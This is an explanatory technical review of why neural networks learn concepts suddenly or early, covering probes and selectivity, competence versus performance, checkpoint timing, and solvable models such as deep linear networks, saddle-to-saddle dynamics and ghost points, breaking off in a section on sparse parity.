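# Sudden and early concept learning in neural networks: theories, training dynamics and measurement

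## What counts as learning a concept, and what counts as sudden

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers train it on examples rather than writing its behaviour by hand. A concept is a property that varies from one example to the next, such as the colour of an object or the part of speech of a word, and that a network can come to represent and use through training.

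Neural networks often learn unevenly. Some show no trace of a skill for thousands of rounds of training and then acquire it quickly. In others, researchers can detect a concept inside the network well before it shows up in any test of the outputs. Theories of why this happens, and disputes about how often it does, depend heavily on how one defines "learned" and "sudden".

### A network that draws coloured circles

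In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on simple synthetic pictures. Each picture was 32 pixels wide and showed one circle, red or blue, large or small, at a random position. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue circles. Each picture came with a short list of numbers giving the circle's colour and size. After training, the experimenters gave the network only such a list as a prompt, and the network drew the picture.

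The network computes with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a score for how wrong the network is. Park and colleagues used a diffusion model, a kind of generator that receives a picture mixed with random noise and predicts the noise. Its loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew, and each step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

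new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², the gradient at w = 1 is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 1.4 and cuts the loss from 4 to 2.56. Real training updates all the weights at once, over thousands of steps, with a fresh batch of examples each time.

Researchers save copies of a network's weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can later test the network as it was at step 500 or step 5,000. Some tests are external metrics, such as the loss or the share of correct drawings, which score the network's outputs. Others are internal measures, which use the weights, the gradients or the representations. A representation is the list of numbers that an inner layer computes for a given input. It differs for a red circle and a blue one, even though the weights stay fixed between training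 steps. A feature is a pattern in the representation that responds to some property of the input, such as a number that goes up whenever the circle is blue.

### Four criteria

Suppose a researcher loads one checkpoint and wants to know whether the network has learned colour. At least four criteria are reasonable:

- The outputs are right. Given the prompt for a large blue circle, the network draws one.
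- A probe can read the concept. A simple model that sees only the representation can tell blue from red.
- An intervention changes the output as predicted. The researcher shifts the representation towards blue, and the drawing turns blue while its size stays the same.
- The network uses the concept on new combinations. Given the prompt for a small blue circle, it draws one, although the training set held none.

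A network can meet one criterion without meeting the others. It can give the right outputs on familiar prompts by memorising three kinds of picture as wholes, without representing colour separately. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make the same point with arithmetic: a lookup table of sums returns correct answers but fails on any sum missing from the table. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, point out that a representation can contain information that no later layer uses, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe detects.

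Interventions address that gap. Write h for the representation and w for the direction that a probe has found for blue. To remove the concept, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), removing the concept gives (0, 4). The first coordinate, which represented colour, becomes zero, and the second is unchanged. To add the concept, we replace h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. If the drawings become less or more blue as predicted, that is evidence that the output depends on this direction. It isn't conclusive, because changing h may also have disturbed another feature. If the output doesn't change, that may only mean that the network also represents colour elsewhere.

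In Park and colleagues' networks, the criteria were met thousands of training steps apart. Midway through training, the prompt for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the familiar kinds, a large blue circle or a small red one. From about step 6,000, adding or subtracting the direction for a concept inside the network reliably produced small blue circles. Ordinary prompts did so only from about step 8,000, and in some of the five runs they never did. The intervention failed at earlier checkpoints, and a quite different method, exaggerating the colour numbers in the prompt, began to work at about the same step as the intervention. Both results suggest that the intervention was not simply supplying the answer itself.

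Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found a similar gap in Pythia-410M, a language model with about 410 million weights that learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The concept was subject–verb agreement, or whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The ease with which a probe could read this from the model's representations rose fastest near step 297, while the model's accuracy in preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones rose fastest near step 1,414. The gap is probably less clean than it looks, partly because the two tests used different sentences. Also, a baseline that uses only the last token before the verb already scores about 85%, and the probe reached 93% only after roughly 1,000 steps, so early on it may have relied partly on that simpler cue.

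A probe can also find a property after the model's outputs have stopped matching it. The same model's predictions were closest to the overall token frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but a probe could still recover each token's frequency from the representations.

### Probes and selectivity

A researcher trains a probe on the representations of a frozen network. For each candidate label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and it picks the label with the highest sum. If the probe labels unseen examples correctly, the representations may well contain information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

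Alternatively, the probe may have learned the concept itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. They gave each word type a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so every occurrence of "run" might get tag 17 and every occurrence of "table" tag 3. Because these labels contain no grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones.

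Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, show why the subtraction matters:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags but differ on the random tags. The probe with 1,000 hidden units memorises the random tags so well that its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 hidden units restores much of the selectivity and lowers accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point.

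The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. ELMo's first layer scores higher than its second on linear probe accuracy (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower on selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, which would help a probe predict both real and random tags.

A raw probe score can rise from one checkpoint to the next merely because the representations identify words better. Selectivity, the real score minus the score on random labels, guards against mistaking this for concept learning. But selectivity can fall even as the concept becomes easier to read. If the real score rises from 80 to 85 while the random-label score rises from 60 to 70, selectivity falls from 20 to 15. Neither the raw score nor selectivity establishes that the network uses the concept, which matters most for claims about what finished language models know.

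### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists faced much the same problem earlier. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, and nobody concludes that the speaker cannot conjugate the verb. Similarly, poor motor control hides what infants know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, yet they stare longer when an unsupported object in a puppet show floats.

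Firestone also describes a case in which allowing for a physical limitation changed little. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but that may be only because they lack the vocal tract for it. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. A claim of hidden competence can therefore be tested and rejected.

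It is awkward to describe a neural network as knowing something. Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can have either without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or fails from nerves despite having mastered the material.

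Millière and Rathkopf use an experiment by Hu and Frank to illustrate how a language model, like the nervous student, can do badly on a test of something it has learned. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering the question requires the model to judge sentences as well as be sensitive to grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the practical rule that a single test, whether passed or failed, does not prove whether a model has a capacity.

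The weak spot in this approach is the phrase "ideal conditions". Almost any network might count as competent under generous enough conditions, since a strong intervention could supply an ability instead of revealing it. Park and colleagues address this problem by defining a network as able to alter a concept if, starting from any kind of picture in its training data, it can produce the kind that differs only in that concept. Their definition doesn't specify how to elicit this ability. Testing on new combinations rules out copying, because the training data contains no examples of them. But a failure on this test under ordinary prompts may still be a failure of performance rather than competence, as it seems to have been for the small blue circles between steps 6,000 and 8,000.

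### Sudden, early and the choice of axis

A rise in a score from step a to step b is sudden if it is short compared with the wait before it, meaning that (b − a)/a is small. A rise is early if it ends after only a small share of the training run. A rise can be sudden or early without being both.

*Pythia* (2023) introduced 16 language models of different sizes, all trained for 143,000 steps on the same public data in the same order, with 154 public checkpoints for each. Suppose a score climbs from nothing to its final level between steps 1,000 and 2,000. On a chart 143 millimetres wide with a linear time axis, the climb takes up one millimetre near the left edge and looks instantaneous. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling of the step count the same width. Since there are about 17 doublings between step 1 and step 143,000, the same climb fills roughly eight millimetres, a little to the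 right of the middle, and looks gradual. By the definitions above, the climb is early because it ends 1.4% of the way through training, but it is not sudden because it lasts as long as the wait before it.

The same thousand-step climb would be sudden and late if it started at step 100,000, because it would last only 1% as long as the wait before it. Logarithmic axes also mislead. A climb that starts at step 20,000 and continues to the end takes up 86% of the run but only the last sixth of a logarithmic chart, so it can look like a jump. This is why improvement looks sudden in some charts of grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen inputs long after it has fitted its training data.

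The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely we can time a change. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the developers saved steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. If a score climbs between steps 1,000 and 2,000, we can't tell from the saved checkpoints whether the climb took fifty steps or the full thousand. The figure of 1,414 for agreement in Pythia-410M comes from this interval. Wang and colleagues find the interval between checkpoints in which a score rises most per unit of log step and report its geometric midpoint, which here is √(1,000 × 2,000), or about 1,414. Using log steps can also change which interval they choose. If a score gained 10 points between steps 256 and 512 and 12 points between steps 1,000 and 2,000, they would pick the later interval, even though the score rose about three times as fast per step in the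 earlier one.

Training progress can also be measured in units other than steps. If an optimiser made larger updates at some point, a lot of learning would happen in few steps. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) checks for this in a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanked-out words. It replots training against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they had travelled. The transitions stayed abrupt on all three measures.

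The vertical axis needs the same care, because a pass–fail score can jump while the underlying probabilities rise smoothly, and a loss averaged over many skills can fall smoothly while individual skills jump. Which score jumps also matters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses "abrupt learning" only for a sudden drop in the training loss, and "grokking" only for a sudden gain in generalisation after the training loss has settled.

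Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions about concept learning. Simplified networks with exact solutions help explain why learning might come in steps, and proofs can establish that features improve while the loss stays flat. Small arithmetic and sequence tasks let researchers work out a mechanism and follow it as it forms. Experiments with synthetic images, in which researchers choose every concept, can compare interventions with prompts. Saved checkpoints of language models help show when concepts are learned in realistic training. Comparing metrics helps determine whether a jump reflects a change in the network or results from the way performance is scored. Tests of finished models can reveal whether knowledge remains unexpressed.

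## Solvable models in which features are learned one after another

A deep linear network only multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. Extra layers don't let it compute anything new, since the product of two matrices is a matrix, but they change how it learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gave formulas for the course of training in such networks, which includes long plateaus, where the loss hardly changes, followed by rapid drops. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used these formulas to explain how networks acquire categories.

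### One mode at a time

In Saxe and colleagues' setting, each input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network predicts the item's properties, such as "can fly". The prediction is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. If the learning rate is small, the weights change little over many examples, so only averages over the data matter. The most important average is the input–output correlation matrix, which measures how strongly each property is associated with each item. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties. For example, one mode might pair the contrast between animals and plants with the contrast between "can move" and "has roots". A mode's strength, s, reflects how much of the data it accounts for.

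Let a be the strength that the network has given a mode so far, so that a starts near zero and ends at s. For a single mode, each layer contributes one number, b for the first and c for the second, and a = bc. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each number in proportion to the remaining error times the other number:

db/dt = c(s − a) and dc/dt = b(s − a)

By the product rule, da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a). The difference b² − c² stays constant during training, so if both numbers start small, they become nearly equal as they grow, and b² + c² is then about 2a. This gives

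da/dt = 2a(s − a)

with time in units that depend on the learning rate. The error, s − a, is largest at the start, but a is then tiny, so learning is slow even though there is a lot left to learn. As a grows, it speeds up its own growth until the error runs out. If a starts at a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

The mode reaches half its final strength at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), and the climb from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/(2s). If the data contain one mode of strength 4 and another of strength 1, with a₀ = 0.001 for both, the stronger mode is half learned at about t = 1.04 and the weaker at about t = 3.45. Their climbs take about 0.55 and 2.20, respectively. The stronger mode reaches 90% at t = 1.31, and the weaker doesn't reach 10% until t = 2.35, so the loss plateaus between those times.

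A single-layer network, by contrast, learns all its modes at the same time, and its loss has no plateaus. Each mode follows db/dt = s − b, with no factor for another layer's weight, so a mode starting from zero reaches half its final strength at t = 0.69 for any value of s.

The starting value a₀ appears in the formula for the wait but not in the formula for the climb. Smaller initial weights therefore leave each climb as long as before and make the wait before it longer. In the last column of this table, the length of the climb is divided by the wait, which is the measure of suddenness from the previous section:

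| Starting value a₀ | Strength s | Wait until 10% | Climb from 10% to 90% | Climb ÷ wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 0.93 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 1.63 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 5.81 | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| 10⁻¹² | 4 | 3.35 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 12.72 | 2.20 | 0.17 |

The ratio goes to zero as the initial weights do, so in principle the transition can be made as sharp as one likes. But the ratio shrinks slowly, because the wait grows only with the logarithm of 1/a₀. At a₀ = 0.001, neither climb is sudden by this measure.

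The wait depends much more strongly on the size of the initial weights in deeper networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses how networks with small initial weights move away from zero. (A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.) With two layers, the wait again grows with the logarithm of 1/(initial size). With three layers, it grows in proportion to 1/(initial size), so making the initial weights ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer. With four layers, it grows with the square of 1/(initial size), so the same change makes the wait about a hundred times longer.

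The equation also shows how an internal measure can change while the loss barely does. For the mode of strength 1, a grows tenfold from 0.001 to 0.01 while the squared error falls by less than 2%, so the loss curve alone would look like a plateau.

### Broad categories before fine ones

Because the wait is roughly proportional to 1/s, the network learns strong modes first. Saxe and colleagues applied this to items generated at the tips of a branching tree. Each property changed at random, with a small probability, along each branch, so items with a more recent common ancestor shared more properties. The broadest distinctions in such data have the largest strengths. A deep linear network therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network had shown the same order, and developmental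 psychologists have long reported it in children.

The model also accounts for some temporary errors. Take four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, of which only the canary can fly. The network's prediction for "the salmon can fly" is a sum of contributions from the modes. The mode that all four items share contributes 1/4, the animal–plant mode adds another 1/4, and the bird–fish mode subtracts 1/2. The network learns the modes in that order, so the prediction first rises to 1/2, as if animals in general could fly, and then falls to the correct value of zero. Gradient descent reduces the total error as fast as it can, which can temporarily increase the error on a particular fact. Saxe and colleagues proved that single-layer networks never make errors of this kind, and compared the errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

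A network may also fail to learn a category at all if the evidence for it is too thin. For a category hidden in noisy data, Saxe and colleagues derived a coherence score:

C = SNR × (items in the category × features in the category) / √(all items × all features)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is how often the category's features occur in its members and q is how often features occur elsewhere. If p is 60% and q is 20%, the ratio is 1. The network can learn a category only if its score is above 1. With this ratio and a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features scores 1.26 and can be learned, while one of 35 items and 35 features scores 0.97 and is not learned at all. This jump depends on how much structure the data has, so it would appear in a comparison of finished networks even if each one had trained smoothly.

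The network learns broad categories before fine ones when the data is tree-shaped, but other data can reverse this order. Saxe and colleagues also studied hierarchies in which groups at some middle level have negatively correlated features. This weakens the categories above that level and strengthens those within it, so the network can learn "bird" before "animal". The network learns stronger modes first, and one can calculate their strengths from the data before training if the inputs are close to uncorrelated. Correlated inputs can speed up or delay the learning of a mode, depending on how they line up with it.

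### From one saddle to the next

Plateaus also occur in networks with nonlinear units, convolutions or attention, for which nobody has such complete formulas. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a common explanation that treats a layer as a sum over interchangeable units. The units are hidden neurons in an ordinary layer and small filters that slide across the image in a convolutional layer. In an attention layer, they are attention heads, which mix information from different positions in a sequence.

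A network with a single unit usually still makes errors after it has been trained until it can improve no further. Copying its weights into a two-unit network and setting the second unit's weights to zero produces a larger network with exactly the same outputs. If a unit with zero weights outputs zero, the gradient is also zero, so gradient descent would not move from this point. But a small change to the second unit's weights could still reduce the error. Such a point, where the gradient is zero but some direction lowers the loss, is called a saddle. Zhang and colleagues proved that the stationary points of narrow networks reappear in this way inside wider ones. Earlier researchers had shown that these are saddles in deep linear networks and, under mild conditions, in other architectures.

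A second theorem gives the paths between saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training. A unit with zero weights keeps them (again assuming that it then outputs zero). The weight settings that satisfy such a condition form an invariant manifold, which training never leaves once inside it. A network with a hundred units may behave on this manifold like a network with one or two. A carefully chosen nudge moves the network from the saddle for one effective unit onto the manifold for two. The network then follows that manifold to the best solution two units can reach, which is another saddle if the error is still above its minimum. Each drop in the loss adds one effective unit, or a few.

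The architecture determines what counts as a simple solution. A linear network passes through solutions with more and more modes, a ReLU network through functions with more kinks, and an attention model through solutions with more active heads.

Real training starts from random weights, though, and a random nudge would disturb every unit at once, so something has to make one unit pull ahead. Zhang and colleagues found two ways this can happen.

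In two-layer linear networks, features are learned one after another because the modes in the data differ in strength. While the weights are small, their components along a mode of strength s grow like e^(st) in every unit, where t is training time. Suppose the weights start at size ε and the two strongest modes have strengths s₁ and s₂. When the weights along the strongest mode reach a size of about 1, those along the second have reached only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With strengths 4 and 1 and ε = 0.001, the second mode's weights are then about 0.006. By this point all the units have aligned with the strongest mode, and together they act as a single unit.

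In networks whose units depend on the square of their input weights, small differences in the initial weights cause features to be learned one after another. A simplified version is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second has only reached 0.038. The ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to about 26. Linear self-attention heads, which are simplified attention heads without the usual softmax step, behave this way.

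Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the two cases respond differently to changes in training. Adding units made little difference to the linear network, but adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus, because with more random starting values the leading ones lie closer together. Giving all the modes equal strength removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues add that data-induced steps lead to low-rank weights, in which many units share a few directions, while initialisation-induced steps lead to sparse weights, in which most units stay near zero.

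Zhang and colleagues simulated a linear network whose initial weights were large but already close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell at once, with no initial plateau, and then went through plateaus and drops as before. So a network can learn in steps without starting near zero, as long as it starts close to a manifold with too few effective units for the task.

The theorems on stationary points and manifolds hold for deep networks of all these types, but the claim that training follows the paths has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues derived the two kinds of separation for approximate equations near zero in two-layer networks, and extended the argument to later saddles by the same reasoning. For steeper nonlinearities and for deep networks, they offer conjectures and simulations. They also report that the account fails for networks of tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs.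 Such a network starts like a linear network and lines its units up with one mode, but its proportional weights don't form an invariant manifold that would lead it to the next saddle.

Bantzis and colleagues proved that when a deep ReLU network first escapes from zero along the fastest direction, the weight matrices of its later layers each have approximately one mode, and the approximation improves closer to the output. The first layers can be more complicated, and they constructed a small dataset for which the first weight matrix has two modes. What happens at the second and later saddles is a conjecture.

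### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how much the architecture matters during the first phase of training. When all weights are near zero, one can approximate a smooth function of them by its lowest-order terms. Because the units of a layer are interchangeable, each must enter the approximation in the same way. Ziyin and colleagues proved that, for smooth layers in which a unit's gradient vanishes when its own weights do,

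f(W) ≈ f(0) + Σ wᵢᵀ A(x) wᵢ

where wᵢ is the list of all the weights of unit i and the sum runs over the units. The matrix A(x) depends on the input and the architecture, and it's the only place where the architecture appears. For an ordinary two-layer network, the leading term for each unit is its output weight times a weighted sum of the inputs, which is the deep linear network again. For standard attention, the leading term just averages over the sequence. The weights that decide which positions a head attends to come in only at fourth order, so they matter little while all the weights are tiny.

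Here, "quadratic" refers to the degree in all the weights of a unit, including the output weight, so the theory covers the linear case of Zhang and colleagues. In their linear self-attention, each term is a product of three weights, and the quadratic term is zero.

If the matrices A(x) for different inputs share the same set of natural directions, training reduces to one equation for the size zₖ of each feature:

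dzₖ/dt = zₖ (rₖ − Σⱼ Cₖⱼ zⱼ)

This is the Lotka–Volterra equation from ecology, where zₖ is the population of a species. Here rₖ is the feature's growth rate, which depends on how well it matches the targets, and Cₖⱼ measures how much features k and j overlap. If features don't overlap, each follows its own S-shaped curve, and setting r = 2s and C = 2 recovers the equation for a linear mode. Overlapping features compete, and once the first has explained enough of what a second would explain, the second's growth rate can turn negative, so that it never appears.

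When features don't compete, feature k switches on at a time of about (1/rₖ) ln(1/ε), where ε is the initial size. As ε shrinks, the gaps between switch-on times grow without limit, and the loss comes to fall in distinct steps.

A staircase with enough steps looks like a slope. Suppose that the growth rate of the kth feature falls off as k^(−α₂) and the amount of loss it removes as k^(−α₁), with α₁ greater than 1. Measure time as τ = t/ln(1/ε). By time τ, the network has learned roughly the first τ^(1/α₂) features. Adding up the loss that the remaining ones would remove gives

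excess loss ∝ τ^(−(α₁ − 1)/α₂)

If α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 1, then by τ = 10 the network has learned about ten features and the excess loss has fallen to roughly a tenth of its initial value. By τ = 100 it has learned about a hundred features and the loss has fallen to roughly a hundredth. Each feature is still learned in a jump, but the jumps are not visible in the summed loss. The discrete-skills model of scaling relies on a similar sum.

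To test the approximation, Ziyin and colleagues trained small perceptrons, convolutional networks and attention layers alongside their quadratic versions, using three different optimisers. The two agreed almost exactly at an initial scale of 0.01 but visibly diverged at 0.2. The task favoured the theory, since the targets came from a quadratic form with a few modes. The power law has narrower support. It appeared with the predicted slope in a network whose features and targets the researchers had built to have power-law strengths, but not in a standard network trained on the raw input. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether natural data have suitable strengths. They also report plateaus that the quadratic form doesn't explain, which they attribute to the higher-order terms.

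### How a concept gets a single direction

The probes and interventions of the previous section assume that a concept has roughly one direction in the representation, so adding "blue" should turn a small circle blue in the same way as a large one. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned*, solved a model of how such a direction forms. Their data have two concepts, shape and colour. The shape direction among red objects is the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and the shape direction among blue objects is defined in the same way. The cosine of the angle between these two directions, α, is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

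This matters for a probe that learns shape from red objects alone and then has to classify blue ones by shape. In an example where perfect alignment gives the probe an error rate of 2.3%, Yang and colleagues' formula gives about 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% (chance) at α = 0.

The shape mode and the shape–colour interaction mode determine α. The interaction mode separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. If ν is the size of the interaction mode divided by the size of the shape mode, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). After long training, ν settles at √(νₓ ν_y), where νₓ and ν_y are the corresponding ratios in the inputs and targets. With νₓ = 0.4 and ν_y = 0.1, ν ends at 0.2 and α at 0.67. If the targets contain no interaction, α ends at 1.

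During training, α can rise well above its final value. From small initial weights, the shape mode grows first and α comes close to 1. Later the interaction mode grows too, and α falls to its final value. The smaller the initial weights, the higher the peak and the longer α stays near it. With small enough initial weights, a researcher who stopped training at any ordinary point would conclude that the alignment was perfect and permanent. The loss falls throughout, even while α falls, so a falling internal score is compatible with continued learning. The network has not forgotten shape, but it has learned something additional that makes the shape direction depend on colour.

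Yang and colleagues assumed that the output layer always has its best possible weights, as if it learned far faster than the rest, and that the data are symmetric in the two concepts. Small convolutional networks trained on pictures of coloured 3D shapes gave qualitatively similar results. Larger initial weights gave a lower peak, and deeper networks ended with better alignment. The choice of nonlinearity matters more, because with ReLU units perfectly clean targets no longer guarantee α = 1, and the result depends more on the inputs.

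They also proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, two common kinds of nonlinearity can't improve a positive alignment and usually weaken it. To see whether this applies to large models, they removed the nonlinearity from one block of the language model Gemma 4 E2B and measured the directions for 18 concepts in pairs of languages. Alignment improved for all 18. Probe accuracy on new cases improved or held steady for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. This supports the result about nonlinearities, but the experiment used an already trained model, so it provides little evidence about the order of events in training.

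### Ghost points in recurrent networks

Abrupt learning doesn't require a saddle in weight space. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, studied recurrent networks, which carry an internal state forward from one moment to the next. The task was to output 0 for a time T and then switch to 1 until time 2T. They reduced the problem to a state κ that starts at zero and a single trainable number r:

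dκ/dt = r + κ²

If r is negative, the state settles at a fixed point and the output stays at 0. If r is positive, there are no fixed points, and for small r the state moves slowly away from zero, then grows rapidly. The slow region near zero is a ghost point, a remnant of the fixed points that vanished when r became positive. The state escapes at time π/(2√r), so the network can set this time by adjusting r. The best value is r* = π²/(4T²), and above it the loss is T − π/(2√r).

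This loss is nearly flat when r is large and steep near r*. With T = 100, a starting point of 10r* and a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the formulas give about 1,540 steps to reach the solution. The loss falls only from 68 to 64 in the first half of those steps, then from 50 to zero in the last tenth. In training runs by Dinc and colleagues, the drop came at about step 1,500. The network's timing had been improving continuously before then, and r stayed positive throughout, so no fixed point appeared or disappeared.

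The steepness makes the solution easy to overshoot. If r falls below r*/4, the output does not switch on before time 2T, the gradient is zero and learning stops for good. Dinc and colleagues calculated from the slope at r* that the largest safe learning rate is 3π⁴/(32T⁵), which is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100. Doubling the delay T makes this rate 32 times smaller, or 16 times smaller if the loss is averaged over time.

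In recurrent networks of 100 neurons restricted to a single dimension of internal feedback, a ghost point also formed before the loss dropped. *A ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports results for 100 such networks trained at a fairly high learning rate. Of these, 74 learned the task at some point, but 54 ended up stuck, so at least 28 had learned it and then lost it. Making the stuck networks' outputs less confident restored a usable gradient, and they recovered. Allowing more dimensions of feedback made learning faster. In networks with no restriction, the loss fell more gradually, which suggests that some of the abruptness came from the restriction.

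### Telling the mechanisms apart

All three mechanisms can produce a plateau followed by a drop, so the shape of a loss curve doesn't identify the cause. Changing the conditions of training does more:

| Change | Data separate the modes | Initial weights separate the units | Ghost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller initial weights | Longer plateaus | Longer plateaus | Not needed for a drop |
| Equal mode strengths | One drop for all modes | Shorter plateaus, still several | No prediction |
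| More units or feedback dimensions | Little effect | Shorter plateaus | Faster learning |
| Longer delay in the task | No prediction | No prediction | Smaller safe learning rate |

Only the first mechanism lets us predict from the data alone which concept is learned first. When the initial weights separate the units, chance differences between runs influence which unit learns first. The ghost model has one trainable number and one skill, so it can't predict the order in which skills are learned.

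These models differ most from ordinary practice in the size of their initial weights. With larger initial weights the plateaus shrink, and with very large ones a network can fit its data while its features hardly change. Zhang and colleagues found that at intermediate sizes, linear networks and attention models still learned simpler solutions first, but with less pronounced plateaus. The predicted order of learning is therefore more likely to hold in practice than the predicted suddenness.

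The other gap is that these models use simplified architectures. The expansion by Ziyin and colleagues excludes ReLUs, bias terms and normalisation layers, at least one of which appears in nearly every modern network. Their theory also doesn't cover Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, although the approximation did track training with Adam in their experiments. The close matches between predicted and observed switch-on times come from data whose modes the researchers knew in advance. To predict when a language model will learn subject–verb agreement, researchers would first have to measure how strong that pattern is in real text, where it overlaps with word frequency and many other patterns that the model is learning at the same time.

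## Proofs that features can improve while the loss stays flat

Deep linear networks can make progress while the loss barely changes. Researchers have proved similar results for nonlinear networks, whose weights can align with useful directions while the output is still too small to reduce the error.

### Good directions, tiny outputs

Suppose that the target y has an average square of 1. The network outputs εg, where g also has an average square of 1 and ε is a small number. Let ρ be the average of g × y, which is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Then

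loss = E[(y − εg)²] = 1 − 2ερ + ε²

lowest loss after rescaling the output = 1 − ρ²

With ε = 0.001, raising ρ from 0 to 1 lowers the loss only from 1.000001 to 0.998001, but it lowers the minimum loss that rescaling could reach from 1 to 0.

Multiplying all the initial weights of a two-layer ReLU network by a factor c between 0 and 1 multiplies its output by c², so the output shrinks faster than the weights do. The directions in which the weights point don't change.

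### Sparse parity

Much of the later work on hidden progress builds on an example from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). Each input is a list of n random numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, always the same k, and the network has to learn which. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. The product of any wrong set is uncorrelated with the label, even if the set includes some of the right numbers, so testing sets one at a time gives no sign of getting closer to the answer.

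The gradient does, however, carry some information about which entries of the input are relevant. If a single ReLU unit has all its weights equal to 1 and the loss is minus the label times the output, the gradient for weight i is minus the average of yxᵢ over all inputs, where inputs whose entries sum to less than zero contribute nothing. When entry i is relevant, yxᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant entries, because xᵢ² = 1; otherwise it is a product of k + 1 entries. The sign of the sum correlates more strongly with the smaller product, so the weights on relevant entries get larger gradients.

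For n = 51 and k = 4, the gradients are about 0.0011 for relevant weights and 0.00007 for irrelevant ones. This difference is hard to detect because the sampling noise in a relevant weight's average gradient falls to 0.0011 only after about 380,000 examples. In general, the difference shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples.

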